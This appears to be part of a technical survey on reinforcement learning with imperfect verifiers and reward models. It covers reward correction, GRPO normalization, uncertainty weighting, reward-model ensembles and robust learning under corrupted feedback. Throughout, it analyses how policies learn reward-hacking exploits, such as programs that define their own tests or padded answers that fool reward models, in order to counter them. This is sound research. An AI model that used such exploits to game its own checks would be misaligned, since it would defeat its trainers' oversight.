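If a network can fit every training example, the effect of weighting fades as training continues. Once the network classifies an example correctly by a margin m, the loss on that example is close to e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by 1/256 gives about e^(−(m + 5.5)), the loss of an ordinary example with a margin 5.5 larger. The network can keep increasing all its margins, so this fixed difference matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a fuller theory.

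L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so limits the margins, restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The weights' effect also faded slowly, so weighting can work well in a short run. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most extreme weightings took over 100 passes to settle, while BERT users normally stop after three or four.

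Policy gradient training doesn't normally meet the conditions for this effect. GRPO samples new rollouts for each update and uses them once or a few times, so the policy has no fixed set of examples to fit perfectly. But the toy model from the previous section shows something similar. Suppose the policy can't solve a prompt honestly, so only the exploit earns a reward, and the exploit starts with a probability of 1%. At full weight, the exploit makes up half of all outputs after 4.6 units of training time. A weight of 0.5 delays this to 8.1 units and a weight of 0.1 to about 25, but the exploit eventually takes over completely at all three weights.

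The weight has a lasting effect when honest successes compete with the exploit, as in the previous section. It also does when the KL penalty is strong, much as L2 regularization made the weights matter for the classifiers. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, an exploit with no honest successes to compete with settles at 60% of outputs at full weight and about 15% at half weight. With a coefficient of 0.001, the setting in Wong and colleagues' experiments, it ends up near 100% at either weight. So on prompts that the policy can't solve honestly, down-weighting mostly just delays the exploit.

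### Correcting the loss

Loss correction keeps every example and every label. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to do this for two classes when the error rates are known. Let a be the share of true negatives with a positive label, and b the share of true positives with a negative label. Write ℓ₊ for the loss the network would have if the label were positive, and ℓ₋ for the loss if it were negative. The corrected loss is

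- ((1 − a)ℓ₊ − bℓ₋) / (1 − a − b) for an example with a positive label
- ((1 − b)ℓ₋ − aℓ₊) / (1 − a − b) for an example with a negative label

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.14ℓ₊ − 0.14ℓ₋ for a positive label and 1.29ℓ₋ − 0.29ℓ₊ for a negative label. The loss for the observed label gets a weight slightly above 1, and a fraction of the loss for the opposite label is subtracted. Averaged over the random label errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label.

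Patrini and colleagues extended the idea to many classes with two versions, both using a table of how often each class turns into each other class. The backward version works like the formulas above but has to invert the table, which works poorly when the labels carry little information. The forward version changes the prediction instead. If the network gives an example a 90% chance of being positive, the probability of seeing a positive label is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and the forward version compares that number with the noisy label. The CIFAR-10 comparison used the forward version, which failed there because its error rates were wrong.

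### From corrected loss to corrected reward

The two-class correction carries over to a verifier that gives rewards of 0 or 1. Here a is the false positive rate and b the false negative rate, which an earlier section wrote as ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. Let r* be the reward that a rollout deserves and r the one it gets. A correct rollout earns 1 − b on average and an incorrect one earns a. One equation covers both cases:

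average of r = a + (1 − a − b) r*

Solving for r*, and using the observed reward in place of its average, gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

This is the formula from the first section, where a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 turned rewards of 1 and 0 into 1.14 and −0.29. The same two numbers multiply ℓ₊ in the corrected loss. A correct rollout gets 1.14 nine times out of ten and −0.29 once, for an average of 1. An incorrect rollout gets 1.14 two times out of ten and −0.29 the other eight, for an average of 0.

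The correction also makes rewards vary more. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the verifier is barely better than guessing, and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4. A correct rollout is equally likely to get either. Its expected reward is still 1, but it takes many rollouts for the observed average to get close to that.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO cancels this correction, as the example in the first section showed. The formula only multiplies every reward by the same positive factor, 1/(1 − a − b), and subtracts the same constant, and group normalization removes both.

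This remains true even if the error rates differ between prompts, because GRPO normalizes each prompt's group separately. Only differences between rollouts for the same prompt can remain after normalization.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the formula with GRPO and the small model Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved. The last column shows the results with their remedy, the new scale described in the first section.

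| Source of reward errors | Raw rewards | Formula only | Formula and new scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama-based reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

El Mansouri and colleagues take the lower scores in the middle column as confirmation that the formula needs the new scale. But by their own argument, the first two columns should be nearly identical, so a difference of 3.7 points between them suggests that scores vary a lot by chance from run to run. The remedy's gains over raw rewards are smaller than that difference, at 2.2 to 2.8 points.

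The gains were larger with Dr. GRPO, where the factor does not cancel out. With the AceMath reward model, correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. However, the correction used a single pair of error rates for all prompts, so it multiplied every advantage by the same number, about 1.7 in this case. A trainer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate and lowering the KL coefficient.

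The same model reached 71.0% when artificial errors (a = 0.1 and b = 0.2) were added to its rewards and corrected for, and 65.7% with error-free rewards. Undoing errors can't by itself explain why the corrected run did better than the error-free one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but a stronger reward signal relative to the KL penalty seems at least as likely.

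*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation can make up for verifier errors. The experiments added errors to the rewards on GSM8K and increased the number of rollouts per prompt, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The gap in accuracy persisted even with substantially more computation, which suggests that verifier errors do more than weaken the training signal.

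### Error rates that differ within a group

A correction can still have an effect under GRPO if the verifier is less reliable on some rollouts than on others, but the formula can then give suspicious programs a higher reward than ordinary ones. Suppose two programs for the same exercise pass the tests. One is ordinary, and the tests accept 5% of wrong programs of its kind. The other defines its own test function, and the tests accept 60% of wrong programs of that kind. The tests reject 10% of correct programs of either kind. The formula gives the ordinary program a corrected reward of 1.12 and the suspicious one 1.33.

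The suspicious program gets the larger reward because a failing program of the same kind would get −2, and the formula is only meant to be right on average. The averaging fails if the exploit always passes, because there are then no failures to offset the larger rewards. In that case, a is 1 and the denominator is negative.

For a single suspicious rollout, it makes more sense to use the probability that it is correct, as in the reward correction from the first section. If one fifth of the programs of each kind are correct, an ordinary program that passes has an 82% chance of being correct, while a passing program that defines its own tests has a 27% chance. The ordinary program therefore ranks higher, as it should. But the trainer needs to know how often each kind of program is correct, and that changes as the policy learns.

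### Two corrections for imperfect verifiers

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds two corrections to GRPO training for mathematics. The backward correction is the corrected reward described above. The forward correction reweights the rollouts' gradients and needs only the false negative rate.

Knowing one of the verifier's error rates can be enough. Suppose the verifier rejects correct rollouts at rate b and accepts incorrect ones at rate a, and each accepted rollout gets a weight of b and each rejected one b − 1. If b = 0.1, a correct rollout gets 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 once, for an average of 0. An incorrect rollout gets −(1 − a − b) on average, which is −0.7 if a = 0.2. So whatever a is, the updates on average push down incorrect rollouts and leave correct ones alone, provided the verifier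 is better than guessing.

These weights are just the raw reward minus 0.9, so subtracting the group mean would cancel their effect too. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by applying both corrections after group normalization.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate with an appeals process, in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers that a rule-based verifier has rejected (about 10% of them, according to Gupta and Joshi). Rechecking only rejected answers suits rule-based verifiers because their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, their rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, leaving only half the signal.

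Both corrections beat uncorrected training, and forward correction was more robust to heavy noise. When the researchers added false negatives that depended on an answer's format, forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Correcting a judge of computer use

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the corrected reward to agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking, typing and scrolling. Such tasks rarely have an automatic check, so they used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to classify whether the agent had finished the task, based on the task description and the final screenshot.

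Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks covering 42 applications on each of three operating systems. They used two thirds of the tasks for training. People labeled the outcomes on the other third, and the researchers used these labels to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each system. They then trained the agent UI-TARS with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using either the judge's raw verdicts or the corrected rewards. In one setup they trained a single agent on all three systems together, and in another they trained a separate agent for each system. The figures are percentages of benchmark tasks completed.

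| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One agent, raw rewards | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate agents, raw rewards | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Agents trained on corrected rewards did better than agents trained on raw rewards in all six comparisons. Agents trained on raw rewards still beat the untrained agent every time, so the judge was useful even without correction.

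It is less clear that removing bias caused the gains. PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, but a separate agent for one operating system still gets the same factor and constant on every task. PPO's learned baseline can absorb most of the constant. The factor mainly strengthens the reward signal, and this effect disappears if the implementation standardizes advantages. Sumyk and Kosovan themselves mention that such changes don't affect policy gradients in expectation.

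The correction could change the balance between tasks only for the agent that learned all three systems, because only that agent was trained with more than one error rate. That agent gained 1.4 to 2.0 points, while the separate agents gained 1.4 to 8.5 points, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Sumyk and Kosovan report a single success rate for each setup, so chance may explain part of the difference. A run with raw rewards and a retuned learning rate would help settle the question.

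### A policy produces its own data

A labeled dataset stays the same during training, so if 1% of the labels are wrong on the first pass, 1% are still wrong on the hundredth. But a policy generates its own examples, and it generates more of whatever earns a reward.

A wrong label can do less harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, because it does little harm if the policy never produces the wrong answer. Suppose an answer key says 17 when the right answer is 12. Supervised training on that key pushes the network toward 17 every time. In GRPO, if none of the 16 rollouts in a group answers 17, all rewards and advantages are 0. If one rollout answers 17, it gets an advantage of 3.87, and the other 15 get −0.26 each, including any that answered 12.

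*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* divides wrong labels into active ones, which the policy's rollouts can match, and inactive ones, which they can't. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) makes the same point for speech recognition, where a policy learns from another model's imperfect transcripts. Training pushes the policy toward a wrong word in proportion to how often the policy already produces it. The paper calls this "self-limiting rather than self-correcting", and it limits the damage only while the wrong word is rare.

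Wrong labels are particularly harmful when they match the policy's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys made from the model's own wrong answers. Earlier studies had found that such keys did little harm to training. Zhu and Kang rechecked the keys with a stronger model and by hand, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong ones were right.

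After removing those, Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong keys alone lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points compared with clean keys. But the average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean keys, because the policy already favored the wrong answers. They call this a confirmation bias loop.

Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction with half the answer keys wrong and found no consistent improvement over plain GRPO, even when they gave it the true error rates. They saw the same on database queries with real human annotation errors, where the corrected runs ended 5.1 to 16.3 points behind runs on clean data. The correction assumes that every right answer has the same chance of rejection, but a verifier with a wrong key always rejects the right answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer.

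*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes its results more optimistically. It also replaced right answers with the model's most common wrong ones, and most of its models stayed close to their performance with correct keys when up to 30% of the keys were wrong. The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests, since Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only 1.5 points at 10% wrong keys. Robustness also depended on the model, as Llama learned the wrong keys nearly as fast as the right ones.

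Exploits also change the error rates that the corrections rely on. In the toy model with an honest solution, the policy starts with 1% exploits and 89% ordinary failures. If the verifier accepts every exploit and rejects every ordinary failure, it accepts 1 in 90 wrong outputs, a false positive rate of about 1%. After training at full weight, 91% of outputs are honest successes, 9% are exploits and none are ordinary failures. The verifier hasn't changed, but it now accepts every wrong output the policy produces, so its false positive rate is 100% and the denominator 1 − a − b is zero.

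There is evidence of such drift outside the toy model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, not involving reinforcement learning, in which a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that their judge's error rates may shift as the agent improves. Rates measured before training can go out of date, so a trainer who uses them should remeasure them on the current policy's rollouts. Even with up-to-date rates, the corrections proposed by Cai and colleagues and by El Mansouri and colleagues have not been tested on errors that the policy could learn to exploit, according to Gupta and Joshi.

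Removal also works differently in supervised learning and reinforcement learning. A mislabeled photograph is gone once the trainer deletes it, but a discarded exploit can reappear in the next batch, so the detector has to catch it every time. Wrongly discarding an honest rollout does less harm than losing a labeled example, because the policy can try the same prompt again. Retrying doesn't help, though, if the detector flags the same honest style every time.

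## How can a reward model's uncertainty set a sample's weight?

A reward model can estimate the uncertainty of its score for a particular answer, which an average error rate doesn't show. A trainer can use this estimate to lower the answer's reward, which researchers call pessimism, or to shrink its advantage, which is down-weighting.

### Lowering the reward or shrinking the advantage

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe a group of four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a concise, useful answer a score of 8. Another answer is long and padded with bold type and repeated buzzwords. It is unlike most answers and hard to judge, and the reward model gives it 20. This raises the group mean to 9, so GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good answer −0.15, and the update discourages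 the good answer.

The other two scores must add up to 8, and scores of 5.5 and 2.5 reproduce the published advantages. The table shows how all four advantages change if the reward model is unsure only about the padded answer.

| Treatment of the padded answer | Padded (20) | Good (8) | Third (5.5) | Fourth (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66 | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.98 |
| Deduct 10 from its reward | +1.25 | +0.53 | −0.36 | −1.43 |
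| Deduct 15 from its reward | −0.13 | +1.41 | +0.13 | −1.41 |
| Multiply its advantage by 0.1 | +0.17 | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.98 |

The padded answer's advantage becomes negative if the deduction exceeds 14.67 points, the gap between that answer's score and the average of the other three. Even the smaller deduction helps the good answer, because it lowers the group mean. The weight can't change an advantage's sign, so the padded answer keeps a small positive advantage and the good answer's advantage stays at −0.15.

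On an uncertain low score, the two methods pull in opposite directions. Down-weighting softens the push against the answer, while pessimism strengthens it.

### Pessimism with several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and tested three rules for combining their scores:

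- the mean of the scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models score an answer 9, 9, 9, 8 and 2. The mean is 7.4 and the worst case is 2. The variance is 7.44, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 7.4 − 0.5 × 7.44 ≈ 3.7. The mean offers little protection when some models overrate a bad answer, but the worst case protects as long as at least one model scores it correctly.

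Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, both to label the comparisons that the small reward models learned from and to measure the trained policy's true quality. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With PPO, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced over-optimization but didn't stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without visibly hurting performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which clearly hurt the final policy.

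Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data. The smallest ones averaged 65.8% on summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

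Eisenstein and colleagues got better policies from ensembles of models with different pretraining runs than from ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Even the better ensembles missed some exploits. In one example, every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Policies trained against ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for summary quality. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the worst-case rule did worse than the alternatives they tried, including the median.

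### Pessimism with a single reward model

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduced AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from one existing reward model. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used ordinary comparisons to train a reward model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The training loss averages the predicted preference over the reward distributions of the two responses, so a small σ lowers the loss when the model ranks a pair correctly, and a large σ lowers it when the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

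Sun and colleagues measure an answer's uncertainty, u, as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other recent answers. They use overlap rather than σ alone because a given spread matters less when the means are far apart. The policy trains on r − λu, where u runs from 0 to 1.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with PPO, and GPT-4o mini compared its answers with GPT-4o's. The table gives the highest win rate Qwen2.5-3B reached with each reward model, and the training step at which that happened.

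| Reward | Highest win rate (%) | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 49.1 | 640 |
| Ensemble, mean | 47.0 | 896 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 50.3 | 896 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 47.8 | 896 |
| Mean minus 10 times the overlap | 54.7 | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline but barely raised the peak, if at all. The overlap penalty delayed the decline and raised the peak, though there is only one figure per method. With λ = 50, the policy failed to explore and didn't learn a stable strategy.

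Oddly, the overlap penalty can deduct far less from an exploit with an extreme score than from an ordinary answer. Suppose recent answers all have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a padded answer has a mean of 20. If the padded answer's standard deviation is also 2, its overlap is about 0.001. If the reward model is three times as uncertain about it, with a standard deviation of 6, the overlap is still only 0.19, while an ordinary answer has an overlap of 1. With λ = 10, the padded answer then loses 1.9 points and the ordinary answers lose 10. Scores in real training are more spread out than this, and the penalty evidently helped, but the gain may not come from penalizing exploits with extreme scores.

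### How large should the deduction be?

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the deduction from a distribution over possible rewards. Imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution with a worse one, but who pays a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. The expected reward after the adversary's best move, including that price, is

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

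where E is the average over the believed distribution. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches 0, r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward. If the distribution is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so all three of Coste and colleagues' rules are special cases or approximations of one formula.

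The normal approximation can be poor when the scores are skewed. For the scores 9, 9, 9, 8 and 2 with β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 2.8. The normal approximation gives −0.04, although no model scored the answer below 2. The paper still recommends the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimated from five scores has a typical error of about 71%.

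For simplicity, the paper sets β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, though it notes that the two can differ. At Wong and colleagues' coefficient of 0.001, λ would be 500, and a standard deviation of 0.1 would lower an answer's reward by 5 points, more than the reward for a passing program in their environment. Anyone training with a weak KL penalty therefore needs to choose λ separately.

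The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign. If the trainer averages over the uncertain reward, with no adversary, the result for a normal distribution is μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty then raises the reward, because the best policy under a KL penalty depends exponentially on reward, so a possible high score adds more than an equally likely low score takes away. The case for a deduction therefore rests on the expectation that the policy will seek out the reward model's overestimates, not on uncertainty alone. The paper doesn't compare the two formulas in training experiments.

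### From a prediction interval to a weight

Pan and colleagues turn uncertainty into a weight on the advantage. Their method, UARM, has five steps:

1. The reward model predicts a set of quantiles of an answer's rating instead of a single score. It trains on a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, predicting one point too low costs 0.9 and one point too high costs 0.1. The median serves as the reward.
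2. The trainer calibrates a prediction interval on rated answers that the model didn't train on. The predicted quantiles divide the rating scale into bins that should be equally likely. For each rated answer, the trainer finds how many adjacent bins it takes to cover the true rating, always using the narrowest block of that size. The trainer then picks the number that covers 90% of these ratings.
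3. For a new rollout i, the same number of bins gives an interval of width φᵢ. A wide interval means that the reward model is unsure. The method converts the width into a noise variance, nᵢ = (φᵢ/1.645)².
4. The variance of the rewards in the group contains both real differences in quality and noise. Subtracting the average nᵢ leaves the signal variance S, which the method keeps slightly above zero.
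5. The new advantage is

Aᵢ = S/(S + nᵢ) × (rᵢ − mean)/√S

The first factor is the weight, which is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the signal and close to 0 when the noise is much larger.

Step 3 seems to overstate the noise. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance.

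Each answer's weight depends on its uncertainty, but the mean in step 5 is the ordinary group mean. In the group of four, that mean stays at 9 however uncertain the padded answer's score is. The good answer scores 8, so it keeps a negative advantage. The table below applies the formula to that group, assuming the other three answers have intervals 2 points wide.

| Width of the padded answer's interval | Its weight | Its advantage | Good answer's advantage |
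|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | +1.63 | −0.15 |
| 16 | 0.17 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| 20 | 0.04 | +0.18 | −0.33 |
| 22 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

As the padded answer loses influence, the update lowers the good answer's probability more, because it divides by √S, which shrinks as the estimated noise grows. At a width of 22, the average noise exceeds the group's variance, and every advantage falls to nearly zero, including those of the three answers for which the reward model's uncertainty is low.

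A weighted mean would correct the sign of the good answer's advantage. With the weights from the second row, the mean would be about 6.2, and the good answer would score above it. The same baseline problem arises when a trainer masks an exploit only after computing advantages.

The method does better when the reward model's uncertainty is the same across a group. If noise accounts for three quarters of the variance in the group's rewards, the formula halves every advantage, whereas ordinary GRPO would scale the noise up to full-size advantages. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved the quality and diversity of answers from a policy trained with a learned reward model.

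Pan and colleagues' reported experiments test reward prediction and include no policy training, although the abstract mentions less reward hacking. On three datasets of rated answers, they measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained (R²) for the half of the test answers where its uncertainty was lowest. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.543, compared with 0.527 for the best competing methods and 0.357 for a baseline with no uncertainty estimate. The method also had the highest R² on the other two datasets. These results are evidence that the intervals identify reliable scores on familiar data. The calibration answers come from the same distribution as the training data, and Pan and colleagues warn that the intervals may become less reliable as the policy moves away from it.

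### Training policies with uncertainty weights

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train policies with weights of this general kind. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how far the reward model would have to change before an answer's advantage switched sign. They consider changes only to the reward model's last layer, which converts its internal representation of an answer into a score. The smallest change that flips the sign is then

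Δᵢ = |Aᵢ| / dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance between the answer's internal representation and the group's average. An answer has a small Δ if its score is close to the mean or if it looks unusual to the reward model. The weight is 1 − ε/Δᵢ.

For example, if ε = 0.5 and d = 2, an answer with an advantage of +4 has a Δ of 2 and a weight of 0.75, so its new advantage is +3. An answer with an advantage of +0.5 has a Δ of 0.25 and a weight of −1, so its new advantage is −0.5. The method therefore reverses the update for answers whose advantages have the least certain signs, as well as down-weighting others. The trainer chooses what share of each batch gets a negative weight. In the best setting for the smallest policy, the share was 40%.

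The main comparison starts from Dr. GRPO. The figures are win rates, the percentage of the policy's answers that a separate large model judged better than reference answers. The ensemble column uses the mean score of three reward models minus a penalty for disagreement among them.

| Task and policy | Before training | No weights | Ensemble penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
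| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The weights helped most where training without them performed badly. On instructions, both policies got worse when trained without weights and improved when trained with them. On summaries, the weights made no real difference to Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the standard deviation across seeds was 3.1 points without weights and 1.9 with them.

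The 39-point gap in the first row depends partly on when training stopped. The unweighted policy peaked at 55.8% and then declined, while the weighted one peaked at 62.1%, so a trainer who stopped the unweighted run at its peak would have lost only about 6 points. But finding that peak requires a trustworthy judge, which the trainer lacks in practice. The experiments also used the large judge to choose the settings for every method.

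Ono and colleagues found that most answers with small weights had scores close to the group mean. How unusual an answer looked had much less effect on its weight. A simpler version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3% in the first setting, so most of the gain over 21.0% didn't depend on recognizing unusual answers. A run with the negative weights clipped at zero would help show how much of the rest of the gain comes from reversing updates.

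Performance collapsed with or without the weights when the KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, so the weights didn't replace the penalty. They also lowered scores when the reward model had overfitted its training data. With a reward model trained on 20 passes' worth of generated comparisons, the unweighted policy scored 64.1%, and the weighted ones scored between 43.0% and 56.1%, depending on the setting.

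A simpler design multiplies each update by the judge's confidence. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that writes its own questions, answers them and grades the answers. Each answer's weight is the product of the question's quality score, the model's confidence in that score, and its confidence in the grade. The method keeps this weight between 0.1 and 1 so that uncertain samples still contribute and the policy keeps exploring.

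However, their confidence measure hardly differs between a sure judge and an unsure one. It divides the entropy of the next-token distribution by the largest entropy the vocabulary allows, then subtracts the result from 1. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" still gets a confidence of 0.94 on that token. The reported benchmark results also provide little evidence about whether the weights work, because they are hard to believe. A model with 0.6 billion parameters rises from 44% to 95% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

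Outside language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards when an ensemble disagrees or when human ratings vary a lot. It reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated robots, which are small environments. Because the discount applies to the reward, its effect depends on where the reward scale's zero is.

### Confident mistakes

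A reward model can assign a wrong score with high confidence. Sun and colleagues showed this by reversing some of the preferences in the training data. As the share of reversed labels rose toward one half, their model's confidence fell, as it should. Beyond one half, its confidence rose again, because it reflected how consistent the labels were, even when they consistently favored the worse answer.

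People's ratings can be consistently biased too. If raters tend to prefer long answers, every model trained on their comparisons can learn that preference with confidence. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would make the estimate more certain but no less biased. This would explain why Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles gave high scores to wordy replies. Weighting by uncertainty would barely reduce the weight of such replies.

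The sign-based weights have a related weakness. An exploit that scores far above its group has a large advantage. Unless its internal representation is also very unusual, the sign of that advantage seems reliable, and the exploit gets a high weight in the update.

### Good answers that look unfamiliar

Uncertainty can also be high when nothing is wrong with the answer. Sun and colleagues measured higher uncertainty on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on the everyday chat their reward model was trained on.

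Pessimism does little harm when every answer to a prompt is equally unfamiliar, because subtracting the group mean removes a deduction that all of them share. It mainly penalizes a single unusual answer among familiar ones, such as a new method for a problem that the policy usually solves in a standard way. Suppose the answer that scored 20 in the group of four was excellent but unusual in style. Deducting 15 points would teach the policy to avoid that style, while a weight of 0.1 would still reinforce it slowly. If the answer were a real exploit, the deduction would be the better choice, but the uncertainty is the same in both cases.

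*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sets a threshold on the reward model's uncertainty about each comparison between two answers. If the uncertainty is above the threshold, a stronger language model makes the comparison instead. The trainer then computes advantages from all the comparisons as usual. Because the stronger model judges only uncertain comparisons, it can't correct mistakes the reward model makes confidently.

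Updating the reward model doesn't require its uncertainty estimate to flag its errors. Without weights, retraining it as the policy changed raised the win rate in Ono and colleagues' first setting from 21.0% to 57.6%, close to the 60.0% achieved with weights alone. Using both gave 62.3%, though each result with retraining comes from a single run.

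## What can robust reinforcement learning guarantee when some feedback is corrupted?

Uncertainty estimates miss the errors that a reward model makes confidently. In robust reinforcement learning, researchers assume a limit on how much corruption there can be, rather than trying to recognize errors by how they look. They then prove how much worse the learned policy can get if an adversary does as much harm as possible within that limit.

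### The adversary's budget

One kind of corruption budget limits the share of the data that an adversary can alter. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the adversary see every action and its true reward, then substitute any reward and any next state. It can tamper with at most a share ε of the training episodes. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses a closely related model for rewards, Huber contamination, in which each sample comes from the adversary with probability ε.

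The other kind of budget, C, is the total size of all the changes. Changing ten rewards by 1 each gives C = 10, and so does changing a hundred rewards by 0.1 each.

An attacker who can corrupt only a small amount of feedback can still do a lot of damage to an unprotected learner. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites an attack that makes a learner choose the attacker's favorite action in almost every round, while the total corruption grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

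Corrupted feedback makes some loss unavoidable. Suppose answer A succeeds 50% of the time, and answer B succeeds either 51% or 49% of the time. If the true rate for B is 51%, an adversary can make it look like 49% by turning B's successes into failures in 2% of episodes. The learner then can't distinguish the two cases, however much data it collects, and either choice is one percentage point worse than the best answer in one of them. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ε/2, where ε is the fraction of corrupted episodes, and that the limit is higher in tasks with many steps.

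### Why a plain average fails

Suppose nine honest rewards for an action are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.5. If the adversary adds a tenth reward of 100, the mean rises to 10.45. A larger fake reward would raise the mean further, without limit.

Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) limit the damage by trimming. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, they find the median, keep the fraction 1 − ε of values closest to it, and average those. With ε = 0.1, this drops the 100 and gives 0.5 again. The adversary does better with a fake reward of 0.75. It is closer to the median than the honest 0.2, so trimming drops the 0.2 instead and the average becomes 0.56. Trimming removes any fake reward above 0.8, so the adversary can raise the estimate by only about 0.07.

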